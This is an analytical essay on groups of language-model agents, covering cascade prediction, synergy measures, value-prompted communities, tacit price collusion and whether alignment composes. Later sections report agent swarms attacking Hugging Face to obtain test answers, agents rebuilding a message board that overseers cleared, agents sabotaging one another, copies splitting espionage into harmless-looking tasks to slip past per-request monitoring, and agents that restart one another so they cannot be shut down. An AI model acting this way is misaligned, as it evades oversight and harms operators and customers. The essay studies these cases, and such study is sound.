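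Baumann and Starnini describe an agent by a function f(m, k), the probability that it shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. To measure f, they gave a single agent exactly the prompt that agents in the network receive, 200 times for each combination of m and k, and counted the yes answers. Nobody could do this with people, because they would remember the question. Covering agents with up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post.

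An agent may get several chances to share, so the probability that it has shared by the time m of its contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] · [1 − f(2, k)] · … · [1 − f(m, k)]

The product is the probability that the agent declined every time. In an invented example, an agent has three contacts and shares with probability 0.2 when one contact has shared, 0.5 when two have and 0.9 when all three have. F is then 0.2 after one contact has shared, 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.96 after three.

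To get from one agent to the network, pick an agent that has not shared and let q be the probability that a given contact of it ends up sharing. That contact has two other contacts, each of which also shares with probability q. If every agent has three contacts and 10% of agents are seeds, q has to satisfy

q = 0.1 + 0.9 · [2q(1 − q) · 0.2 + q² · 0.6]

The 0.1 is the chance that the contact is a seed. The bracket is the chance that a non-seed contact shares after one or both of its other contacts have. A cascade grows from the seeds and stops at the smallest solution, q ≈ 0.16. A non-seed agent with three such contacts shares with probability about 0.11, so the cascade ends with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11, or about 20%, of the agents sharing.

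The full calculation averages over agents with different numbers of contacts but has the same form. It assumes that an agent's contacts seldom know one another, which poorly describes most groups of friends.

For four posts on three kinds of network, the calculated cascades closely matched simulations in which the language model made every decision. The match included the share of seeds at which a cascade jumps from a small part of the network to most of it. Two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that they expected the match, since an agent's decision depends only on the post, m and k, and they had measured that dependence.

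### What a simpler measurement misses

Whether an agent shared a post depended on more than the fraction of its contacts that had shared it. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post did so itself with a probability of at most 0.01, while one that saw 20 of 100 contacts share it did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

Baumann and Starnini repeated the calculation with a single response averaged over agents with few and many contacts. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, this predicted that seeding 1% of the agents or fewer would set off a large cascade. With the full response, which the simulations followed, it took between 4% and 13%. The averaged prediction was too low because well-connected agents share after a smaller proportion of their contacts has shared, and agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the network but 94%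 of the weight in the average. The error disappears when all agents have the same number of contacts and grows as the numbers become more unequal.

Measuring the response in one large group, as earlier studies had done, was usually worse. That response made every post spread widely from seeds of only 0.5% when it was applied as a share of contacts, but made posts hardly spread at all when it was applied as a count.

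A fixed correction can't repair such errors because they go in both directions. On a sparse network, the averaged response underestimated the reach of the gun post by up to half of all agents. The average hid the fact that agents with three contacts shared that post 82% of the time after just one contact had shared it, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

These results all come from one model, one prompt wording and four posts, and the agents had no memory. The predictions are also least reliable near a tipping point, where an operator would most want a good forecast, because a small error in the measured response grows there as it passes from agent to agent.

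### More than the sum of its parts

People who say that a group is more than the sum of its parts often mean that its members together carry information that none carries alone. Information theory can make this exact by measuring information in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose A and B each have a coin, and a lamp lights according to one of three rules.

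| Rule | Bits from A's coin alone | Bits from B's coin alone | Bits from both coins | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coins always match, and the lamp lights on heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| The coins are independent, and the lamp lights when A's shows heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
| The coins are independent, and the lamp lights when they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

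The last rule is the exclusive-or of two bits. Someone who sees only A's coin learns nothing about the lamp, because B's coin is equally likely to match it or differ from it, but someone who sees both coins knows whether the lamp is on. Redundancy is information that each source gives on its own, and synergy is information that the sources give only together.

Most cases mix the kinds, and the total splits into four parts:

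information from both = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

The information from A alone is the redundancy plus the part unique to A, and the same is true of B. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule. A common rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts that A and B each give alone.

This rule can find synergy where most people would see none. Suppose two independent coins are flipped and the target is the pair of results, which holds two bits. Each coin gives one bit, and the information from the two coins doesn't overlap. But the rule counts one bit as redundant, none as unique to either coin, and the remaining bit as synergy. A positive score therefore means little until researchers compare it with the score of agents that cannot affect one another.

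### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl applied these ideas to the game in which ten agents guess numbers and learn only whether their total is too high or too low. The main experiment had 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for each of three prompts: a plain one, one that gave each agent a persona, and one that also told agents to think about what the others might do. One measure is the information about two agents' next guesses that is available only from their current guesses together, not from either guess alone. Another takes how well the group's current error predicts its next error and subtracts how well each member's guess predicts that next error.

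Groups with both synergy and redundancy did better at finding the number, but neither alone predicted whether a group would find it. Riedl estimates that redundancy increased the benefit of synergy by 27%, and vice versa (p = 0.014). This is plausible because members have to differ to avoid overshooting together, but also have to follow the feedback to approach the target.

The result is an association. A group that succeeds quickly has little time to develop a pattern, so Riedl measured only the first ten rounds and weighted the data to account for the 23% of groups that had already finished. The three prompts led to different styles of coordination, but their success rates did not differ significantly. Riedl also estimated how much the instruction to think about others raised success by raising synergy, but the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

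The evidence for synergy depends on how it is measured. On the measure based on the group's error, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a test that 5% should pass by chance, although tests that pooled the groups were strongly positive. On the measure based on pairs, 37% of plain groups passed, compared with 44% of groups with personas and 18% of groups told to think about others.

Riedl repeated the analysis of pairs with the guesses sorted into three levels instead of two. After removing a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses, Riedl still found synergy in the plain and persona groups but not in the third kind of group. After instead removing the behaviour expected of agents that merely follow the feedback, Riedl found synergy only in the third kind. Riedl prefers the second correction, which deals with the problem of agents that score well without affecting one another. But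 the finding reverses depending on the correction, so it needs confirmation from other games, and this study used only one.

Some failures in the game depended on the model. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Agents running on the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes reasoned endlessly, trying to reconcile a sensible search strategy with feedback that also reflected everyone else's guesses. An ordinary one-player guessing game would never reveal this endless reasoning, but a tester might still find it with one agent by giving it the confusing feedback that a group produces.

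### Should "emergent" mean "synergistic"?

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Researchers now use "emergence" and "synergy" for teams of agents that beat one agent, for people who do better with an AI system, and for the joint work of components inside a model. Riedl and Rosas argue that without a shared definition, nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them. For example, a team's score alone doesn't show whether it beat a single agent because one member happened to know the answer or because the members combined facts that were useless separately.

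They concede that the theory doesn't tell a researcher what to count as a part, which outcome to use, how long a time step should be or how to define redundancy. A complete decomposition is also infeasible for six or more parts, so researchers look at pairs or triples and can miss patterns that involve more agents. They agree that simpler measures remain useful, but argue that these aren't enough because interpreting them requires distinguishing redundancy from synergy.

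The standard works better for teamwork than for the harmful effects that worry safety researchers. Suppose every assistant in the shared-service example always floods the service. Nothing varies, so there is no information to divide and no synergy, but the overload is still a group effect. Riedl and Rosas themselves note that parts that act as clones can supply only redundant information. Many of the problems with groups of language-model agents come from copies of one model doing the same thing.

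Synergy also doesn't make a group unpredictable. Under the exclusive-or rule, seeing only one coin doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is lit at a given moment. But anyone who knows the coins are fair and independent can calculate that it is lit half the time. Riedl's measures capture what we can learn from watching the members during a run, while Baumann and Starnini predict the outcome from how each member responds. A group could therefore count as emergent by the strict standard even if its overall behaviour can be predicted from measurements of one agent.

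### Communities with different values

Measuring responses takes many queries, so a tester might hope to predict the group's behaviour from a description of the agents' character instead. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the values of a whole community and tracked what happened to it. Their 25 GPT-4o agents share three factories. Each agent needs about one unit of resources a day and drops out permanently if it runs short. At full efficiency the factories produce 25 units, just enough for everyone. Agents choose where to work, send messages, give resources away and spend them to create new members. They can also attack one another, and a successful attack removes the victim from the community and gives its resources to the attacker.

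The researchers added a short passage to every agent's prompt that embraced or rejected one of ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Some results were easy to guess. Communities that rejected benevolence or security soon collapsed, and an emphasis on power kept the population low.

Other results were counterintuitive. Communities that rejected tradition had a brief boom and then settled into a more stable state than communities with no added passage. Zhang and colleagues measured stability as the gap between a community's steady population and the lower population below which it tends to collapse. The gap was 19.0 agents with no passage, 5.4 when agents rejected benevolence and 21.4 when they rejected tradition. Rejecting power reduced it to 11.2, even though emphasising power also did harm.

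The agents' behaviour did not follow simply from their values either. Benevolence correlated with sycophancy (0.79). Power correlated with betrayal (0.87), as one would expect, but also with cooperation (0.67). Tradition correlated even more strongly with cooperation (0.93), and agents that embraced it shared resources more equally, yet their communities had slightly smaller populations. A tester who measured only these agents' cooperation would have misjudged how well their community would do.

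Questionnaire scores for benevolence were also a poor guide to group behaviour. GPT-4o scored about 5.5 out of 6 without any passage, and only 5.9 with the passage that embraced benevolence. Yet communities in which every agent had that passage scored almost twice as high on a measure of population over time as communities in which about three quarters of the agents had it.

The passages did more than remove a value. The one that rejected benevolence told agents to "act with indifference toward others' needs" and to focus on their own advantage, so the collapse that followed is unsurprising. Each condition had only three runs, and GPT-5 labelled the behaviours. Zhang and colleagues also say in one place that a community tips when about 25% of agents reject benevolence, and in another that the abrupt changes for that value happen at about 50%. The general pattern is more certain, since a Mistral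 model gave similar results and benevolence had the same effect in communities of 100 agents.

Zhang and colleagues' results count against predicting a community's fate from an agent's values or questionnaire scores. They leave open whether the collapses could have been predicted by measuring how one agent responds to particular situations and calculating the outcome from that, because the study did not try this.

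### How far the method reaches

A language model is a program, so in principle a group's behaviour can be predicted from how each agent responds to every text it might receive and from the rules of its surroundings. In practice, the number of possible texts limits this. Flint and colleagues needed 1,365 possible memories to simulate the naming game, and Baumann and Starnini needed about ten thousand combinations of m and k for each post. If an agent's choice also depended on the order of twenty earlier yes-or-no events, testing each of the roughly one million possible histories 200 times would take about 200 million queries. An agent that spends hours reading code and messages can have more possible histories than anyone could list.

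Testers have to guess which features of an agent's history affect its choices. Predictions based on the proportion of contacts that had shared a post failed badly, though that had seemed a reasonable summary. The successful predictions are all for groups of agents that run on the same model, have a short prompt, and repeatedly make the same small choice. Under those conditions, the predictions also cover tipping points and whole populations that get stuck.

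Researchers have not shown that tests of one agent can predict how a team will behave on long tasks. In Shen and colleagues' tasks, for example, single agents' scores did not predict where a newer model would close the gap between single agents and teams. Tools make prediction harder, because agents can change one another's situation by editing shared files or stopping one another's programs. The three Claude agents that sabotaged one another might also have sabotaged a scripted rival, so a test of one agent could have caught the problem if the tester had thought to include such a rival.

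Predicting a group that mixes models requires measuring each model separately, and Baumann and Starnini tested only one. Separate measurements seem to matter, since prices in Lee's markets depended on which models were selling.

For agents with personas, memory or richer messages, Baumann and Starnini propose refining the measurement in steps. A researcher would start with a single response, then measure one for each persona, then let the response depend on an agent's history, and stop when the prediction matches the simulated group. The gap between prediction and simulation at each step would show how predictable that design is. The comparison still requires running the group, at least on a small scale, so testing single agents could reduce the number of group tests but not replace them.

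## What objective does the group pursue as a whole?

We may be able to predict what a group will do without knowing what goal it is pursuing, or whether it has one. A designer may give the group a goal, its members may have other goals, and their joint behaviour may fit a goal that nobody had. The composite objective is the goal that the joint behaviour fits.

Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a group when doing so helps to predict what the group does. A single termite has no plan for a mound, but we can predict much of what a colony does by treating it as wanting to build one. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots that together gradually shift the politics of a social network's users, although each bot only filters posts or tries to keep people engaged. In 2025 they knew of no real case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

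Dennett's test gives a different result for each of the experiments on prices, opinions and shared resources. The table is an interpretation of those results, and the researchers don't make this comparison.

| Group | Goal for the group from its designer | Goals of the members | Goal that the joint behaviour fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pricing agents | None | Each firm's own long-run profit | Largely the firms' combined profit |
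| Fifty agents choosing between two opinions | None | A leaning towards one opinion | Agreement, on either opinion |
| Five fishermen who empty the lake | None | Each one's own long-run income | None |

### A goal that no firm gave its agent

The pricing agents' instructions mentioned only their own firm's profit. To measure how far their prices depart from that goal, we can model each firm as maximising its own profit plus θ times its rival's. At θ = 0 each firm maximises only its own profit, and at θ = 1 it maximises the two firms' combined profit, as a single owner of both would.

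Let both firms charge the price p, let c be the cost of a unit, and let q be each firm's share of the customers. If firm 1 raises its price slightly, it earns more from each customer who stays. It also loses customers at the rate q(1 − q)/μ, where μ is the 0.25 that sets how different the products seem, and its rival gains customers at the rate q²/μ. Each customer is worth p − c to the firm that gets them. At the price that suits firm 1 best, these effects cancel out:

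q − (p − c) · q(1 − q)/μ + θ · (p − c) · q²/μ = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ = [(p − c)(1 − q) − μ] / [(p − c)q]

At a price of 1.80, for example, each firm sells to about 41% of the customers, so θ is about (0.8 × 0.59 − 0.25)/(0.8 × 0.41), or 0.68. The table applies the formula to prices that Fish and colleagues report.

| Price | Where it occurred | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | Competitive price | 0 |
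| 1.69 | Average of GPT-4 agents with the P2 prompt | 0.46 |
| 1.79 | Average of GPT-5.2 agents with the P1 prompt | 0.66 |
| 1.80 | Ninth round of the published GPT-4 example | 0.68 |
| 1.93 | Monopoly price | 1 |

The GPT-5.2 agents priced as if a dollar of their rival's profit were worth 66 cents of their own. But θ describes their prices, not their motives. A selfish seller may also charge 1.80 if it expects retaliation, or if it thinks a higher price would drive away only about half as many customers as it really would.

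By Dennett's test, an ascribed goal should predict what happens when the market changes. Sellers pursuing their combined profit would stay near the monopoly price however many of them there were. But the prices of Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek-R1 agents fell to within 3% of the competitive level once there were five sellers. The goal also doesn't explain why four GPT-5 nano agents drifted to an average price of 2.62. With four sellers, the formula has 3q in place of q in the denominator. To reach that price, each agent would have to value each rival's profit about four times as much as its own, rather than equally. "Combined profit" is therefore a fair description of some two-seller markets, but not a goal that pricing agents have in general.

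A composite objective can also arise among agents that do different jobs. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, producers divided a market without communicating. *Institutional AI* (2026), which starts from that experiment, also cites work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical" tacit collusion, in which a sales platform and its sellers separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of the AI agents that shop for consumers. Without any agreement, the platform and sellers serve a joint interest at the buyers' expense.

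### Agreement as a goal

The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' opinion experiments earned nothing for matching one another, yet the populations behaved as if agreement had a value of its own. This follows from the formula for a single agent's answer. If m is the majority's lead for opinion A, h the agent's own leaning towards A and β the pull of the majority, the odds that the agent picks A over B are

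P/(1 − P) = e^(2β(m + h))

Now give the whole group of N agents a score:

V = N · (m²/2 + h·m)

When one agent moves from B to A, m rises by 2/N and the score rises by about 2(m + h). The odds of picking A are therefore e raised to β times that increase in the score. Each agent tends to give the answer that raises the group's score, even though it sees only a list of opinions, and β determines how reliably it does so. In models of magnets, physicists call the negative of this score the energy, which a magnet tends to lower.

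The term h·m raises the score when the group supports the opinion its members lean towards, while m²/2 raises it when they agree on either opinion. With h = 0.2, meaning the members lean towards A, the score per agent is 0.7 if everyone supports A, 0.3 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. A group that unanimously supports B can get stuck there because it would have to pass through lower scores to reach 0.7. The agents' answers are partly random, so the group settles slightly short of unanimity, whichever opinion it supports.

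Outsiders can change this score without changing any member. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, 35 agents that always support B join 50 ordinary ones. An ordinary agent then sees an average opinion of 0.59m − 0.41, so a leaning of 0.2 towards A becomes an effective leaning of 0.29 towards B. When the newcomers leave, the old score applies again, but the group may now be on its lower peak. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that in some cases a share of such agents below 10% is enough. They add that a minority could have the same effect by posting more than the others, because agents respond to the opinions they see, not to how many agents posted them.

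Not every group has such a score. Suppose agent A always switches to match agent B, and B always switches to differ from A. If both start with heads, B switches to tails, A follows, B switches back to heads, and A follows. No common score could rise with every move, because after these four moves both agents are back at heads and the score must be what it was at the start. The opinion populations have a score because every agent responds to every other in the same way, which is seldom true of a team with different roles and one-way reports.

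### An outcome that serves nobody

The fishermen who emptied their lake in the first month all caught far less than they could have, so the result is not good however their incomes are weighted. Even the kings in Borah's simulation, who could take whatever was left, usually earned less by draining the pool than they would have by preserving it.

Almost any behaviour fits some goal if we choose the goal afterwards, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that a group has that goal. For example, a fish left in the lake becomes two fish a month later, so emptying the lake at once would fit a group that valued next month's fish at less than half as much as today's. But the agents' instructions referred to long-run income, and groups of the same model with one extra sentence in their memory fished for months longer.

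Financial markets produced outcomes that were good for nobody even before language models could trade. Hammond and colleagues describe the crash of May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs made the crash worse by exploiting brief imbalances in the market, but didn't cause it.

### Groups that choose their own members

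Researchers chose the group's members in these experiments, but agents that find one another may form a group whose goals differ from those of the average agent. In a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, William Anderson argues that rogue swarms, groups of agents that coordinate without permission, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the wider population of agents they come from. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access and is more likely to get stuck working alone, so it has more reason to recruit others.

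Suppose that 10 of 100 agents have an ambitious goal, and that half of those 10 look for allies, compared with 5% of the other 90. About five ambitious agents and four or five others will then look for allies, so ambitious agents make up a tenth of the population but about half of those that start a swarm, even though no agent's goal has changed. Anderson also expects ambitious goals to spread more readily within a swarm, and persistent swarms to be the ones that survive attempts to remove them. OpenAI once cleared the message board its agents were using, without realising what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

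The attack on Hugging Face supports only part of this argument. The agents did look for other agents mainly after getting stuck, but their aim stayed modest. Anderson describes it as getting the answers to their cybersecurity tests, while METR's investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Anderson himself calls the evidence mixed.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

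Even a group with a fixed membership and a fair voting rule may not have one consistent set of judgments. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). In their best-known example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
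|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's rulings contradict each other. Most judges find that there was a contract, most find that the defendant broke it, and most find that the defendant isn't liable. This is called the discursive dilemma. If each judge answered the two factual questions by tossing a coin and then applied the law correctly, this contradiction would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers.

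List and Pettit proved that any voting rule will sometimes produce an inconsistent result if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, counts every member equally and treats all the questions alike. A court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the facts and deriving the verdict, which makes the defendant liable, or by voting only on the verdict, which clears the defendant. The ruling on the same three opinions therefore depends on the procedure.

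The designer of a team of agents faces the same choice. Suppose three agents review a program, which the company will release only if it is both secure and fast. If the agents vote separately on security, speed and release, the team may report that the program is secure and fast but that the company shouldn't release it. Copies of one model would seldom produce this contradiction because they tend to answer alike, so teams with different models or roles are at greater risk.

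Voting can also leave a group without a goal. If one agent ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan the group adopts, two members would rather switch to the same alternative.

### When joining benefits every member

A group could have a consistent goal and still leave some of its members worse off. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out when joining a composite agent benefits every member. They were mainly interested in competing tendencies inside one neural network, but the mathematics applies to any set of agents that fits their definitions.

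One approach describes an agent by the probability it gives to each possible outcome, and assumes that the agent prefers the outcomes it makes likely. The value of an outcome to an agent is the logarithm of that probability. This matches language-model training, which raises the log-probability of the training text. The group as a whole, called the composite, gives each outcome a probability equal to the product of the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. A member benefits if its expected value is higher under the composite's probabilities than under its own.

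With only two outcomes, A and B, two members that differ can't both benefit. Let agent 1 give A the probability x₁ and agent 2 the higher probability x₂. The composite's probability p lies between them. An agent that gives A the probability x gains

(p − x) · ln[x/(1 − x)]

For agent 1, p is higher than x₁, so it gains only if the logarithm is positive, which requires x₁ to be above ½. For agent 2, p is lower than x₂, so it gains only if x₂ is below ½. Since x₂ is larger than x₁, both conditions can't hold, so if one agent gains, the other loses.

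With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. In this invented example, two agents with equal weights are planning a journey.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Bus | 19% | 1% | 5% |
| Plane | 1% | 19% | 5% |

Each agent strongly dislikes the other's second choice, so the product of the two agents' probabilities is small for both the bus and the plane, and most of the probability that the bus and the plane lose goes to the train. Each agent's expected value rises from −0.54 to −0.51. Agent 1 loses a little because the bus becomes less likely and the plane more likely, but it gains more from the higher chance of a train.

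How the group combines its members' preferences also matters. If the composite averaged the probabilities, it would choose the train 80% of the time and the bus and the plane 10% each, and each agent's expected value would fall to −0.81. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some members without harming another. Averaging amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, and the member with the firmest preferences is always worse off as a result. Even with the multiplying rule, some sets of agents are so incompatible that no weights benefit them all.

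The theory assumes a fixed rule for combining members, which groups of language models don't follow. Under the multiplying rule, identical agents form a composite with the same preferences as each agent. But in the opinion model with β = 2 and h = 0.2, each agent picks A 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, while a population of such agents settles with either 99% or about 6% choosing A. Measured by the logarithmic value, every member gains in the first case and loses in the second. Whether a real group serves its members can therefore depend on the group's initial mix of opinions as well as on its members' preferences.

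### The case that alignment does not compose

Much of the concern about these groups is over whether alignment composes, meaning that a group is sure to meet a standard if each of its members does. Whether it composes depends on the standard. If no agent sends customer records outside the company, the group doesn't either. But a group can reveal enough to identify a customer even if no single agent does, because one agent can reveal a date of birth and another a postcode.

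Hammond and colleagues make the strongest theoretical claim, that capable and aligned agents with almost the same objectives can still produce arbitrarily bad outcomes. Suppose two agents run a power grid and have exactly the same goal. The grid is worth 10 if both use a new protocol, 1 if both use an old one and 0 if they use different ones. If both use the old protocol, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may stay there. The same is true if the 1 becomes −1,000 and the 0 becomes −1,001, so the agents can also get stuck with a disastrous outcome.

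Hammond and colleagues also point to abilities that only a group has. One narrow system might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third synthesise chemicals. Together they could design a dangerous compound that none of them could produce alone. Many proposals for making AI safe rely on groups in which one system checks another, and these fail if the two come to pursue the same objective.

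The Cooperative AI Foundation cites real incidents, including one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had used Claude for espionage by having one copy break the work into harmless-looking tasks and other copies carry them out. Together the copies pursued the hackers' objective, which those doing the tasks didn't need to share or know about. Monitoring that looked for harmful requests one at a time missed the pattern. Anderson argues that groups can also lose good qualities that their members have, and cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents, those that accept correction from people, can be collectively incorrigible. As a simple illustration, suppose three agents each shut down when an operator tells them to, but also restart any of the others that stops responding. The operator can stop any one of them, but can't shut down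 all three one after another.

Großmann (2026) generalises from these cases in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. If a model's alignment is supposed to justify releasing it, that alignment must still hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If we need a separate test of the group, the model's alignment did not guarantee the group's. The same problem arises when groups of agents encounter people, institutions and changing incentives, so we would have to establish alignment again at each level.

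One of Großmann's examples, studied by Ensign and colleagues (2018), is software that sends police officers to places where officers have recorded crimes, with no group of agents involved. More officers record more crime in those places, so the software sends still more officers there. This can happen even if the officers record crime accurately wherever they go. Each decision looks reasonable given the data, and the harm comes from the feedback loop in which decisions affect the data used for later decisions.

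### Members that were never fully aligned

No experiment started with agents that fully met the standard researchers used to judge the group. Großmann concedes this about the studies he cites. The opinion agents were "aligned" only in the sense that each followed its own leaning, and the single agents in Shen and colleagues' consultancy already fell short of the constitution on some tasks. Bajaj and colleagues write that changing the speaking order alters the outcome even if every agent follows the same standards, but they had only put those standards in the prompts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had turned off monitoring and used models with weaker refusals for the tests.

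The experiments therefore show that partly aligned agents can form a worse group, while the claim about perfectly aligned agents rests on theory. The power-grid example refutes the claim that aligned agents always form an aligned group, because its agents have identical and harmless goals. It doesn't show how often real groups fail this way, and two agents that could talk briefly would probably agree on the new protocol.

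A weaker question is whether better members make a better group. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports four preregistered studies with 1,584 simulated groups, three models and 16 languages. The researchers varied the share of agents whose prompts began with a passage meant to align them. In English, a larger share reduced what they call collective pathology with all three models. In Japanese, a larger share increased it, but only with the Llama model. The researchers also conclude that alignment deepened "invisible fragmentation" in nearly all the languages, so the experiments don't show that better members usually make a better group. These results come from adding a passage to the prompt and may not carry over to alignment through training. Shen and colleagues' newer model, which nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents in most of their tasks, is better evidence that improving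 the members can improve the group.

Anderson suggests that in the attack at Hugging Face, contact with the others may have made each agent worse, or the swarm may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members. Großmann quotes one agent that noticed the attack was out of scope but continued because its "task [was] impossible, peers doing it", which fits the first description. A tester could check by giving a single agent the same messages and seeing whether it joins in. If it does, we can explain the attack by how agents respond to their peers, and calling the swarm an agent does not help predict it.

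Großmann also gives a reason for caution about calling groups misaligned. If any harmful result counts as proof of misalignment, every failure can be explained that way and the claim can never be tested. He argues that we should judge a system against a target fixed in advance, as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. By the same reasoning, high prices show that a group of pricing agents is misaligned only if someone had first decided that the market should serve its customers.

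### Groups that are better than their members

If good agents can form a bad group, unreliable agents may also form a reliable one. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, argues that human institutions have always worked this way, relying on auditors, reviewers and the separation of duties rather than assuming that their members are honest and competent.

Waites built a system in which Claude 4.5 models write documents. One agent, the Composer, drafts a text from source material. Another, the Corroborator, reads the sources and rejects any draft containing a claim they don't support. A third, the Critic, scores how readable and well argued the text is, from 0 to 100, and the Composer revises until the score is at least 85. The software blocks the Critic's access to the sources, so this restriction doesn't depend on the Critic following instructions.

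A check like this can help a lot. Suppose a writer invents something in half of its drafts, and an independent checker catches 90% of those and passes every honest draft. Of 100 drafts, 50 honest ones and 5 with inventions get through, so the share with inventions falls from 50% to 9%. The benefit is smaller if the checker makes the same mistakes as the writer, which is likely when both run on similar models.

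Of 474 tasks, 69% ended successfully. The Corroborator rejected 381 of the 733 drafts it examined, or 52%. In the 98 projects that went through complete reviews, the Critic's score rose by 25 points on average. In one case, the Composer had to write a literature review from search results that contained only titles, authors and fragments of text. It first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. It then produced a bare list of the papers, which the Critic scored at 28. Finally, though nobody had told it to refuse, it declined to invent anything and proposed four alternatives, which the Critic scored at 85.

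These results don't show that the structure made the system reliable. Waites did not compare it with a single agent that revises its own work, and he calls for controlled experiments. The system's own agents supplied the scores, and a project couldn't succeed until its score was high. Waites takes the nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts as evidence that the Corroborator was discriminating, but random decisions would produce the same split. In the literature-review case, the Corroborator also rejected a draft in which the Composer admitted that the sources didn't suit the task and asked for clarification. The system wrote the paper about itself from its own code and logs, under Waites's direction, which makes independent checks more important. The study describes a plausible way for a group to outperform its members, but we still lack a measurement of how much better it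 does.

### The group's rules are part of the design

Both sides agree that the outcome depends on more than the members. It also depends on speaking order, voting rules, access to information and the penalties for overfishing or overcharging. A designer who can change these can align the group without changing its members. For example, *Institutional AI* proposes a public set of rules to govern agents in a market where producers divide the goods between them.

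The power-grid agents need only a rule for which protocol to use. The two assistants that flood a shared service need a limit on requests, which would make it irrelevant that each gains by flooding. Making the agents care more about their users would not help in either case.

Großmann replies that aligning the group only moves the problem up a level. A well-governed group of agents may still harm people when it meets other groups, and institutions change in response to what AI systems do. He is right that no certificate for a model can cover all of this. But needing a check at each level doesn't make the lower-level checks useless. Engineers test a bridge's steel and then calculate the load on the bridge, and weak steel would make it much harder for the bridge to carry that load.

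The rules are easiest to set when one organisation runs the whole group, as with a company's own team of agents. Rival firms' pricing agents and the assistants of thousands of separate users have no common designer. An authority would have to decide what objective such a group should pursue, and sellers and buyers would disagree about it.
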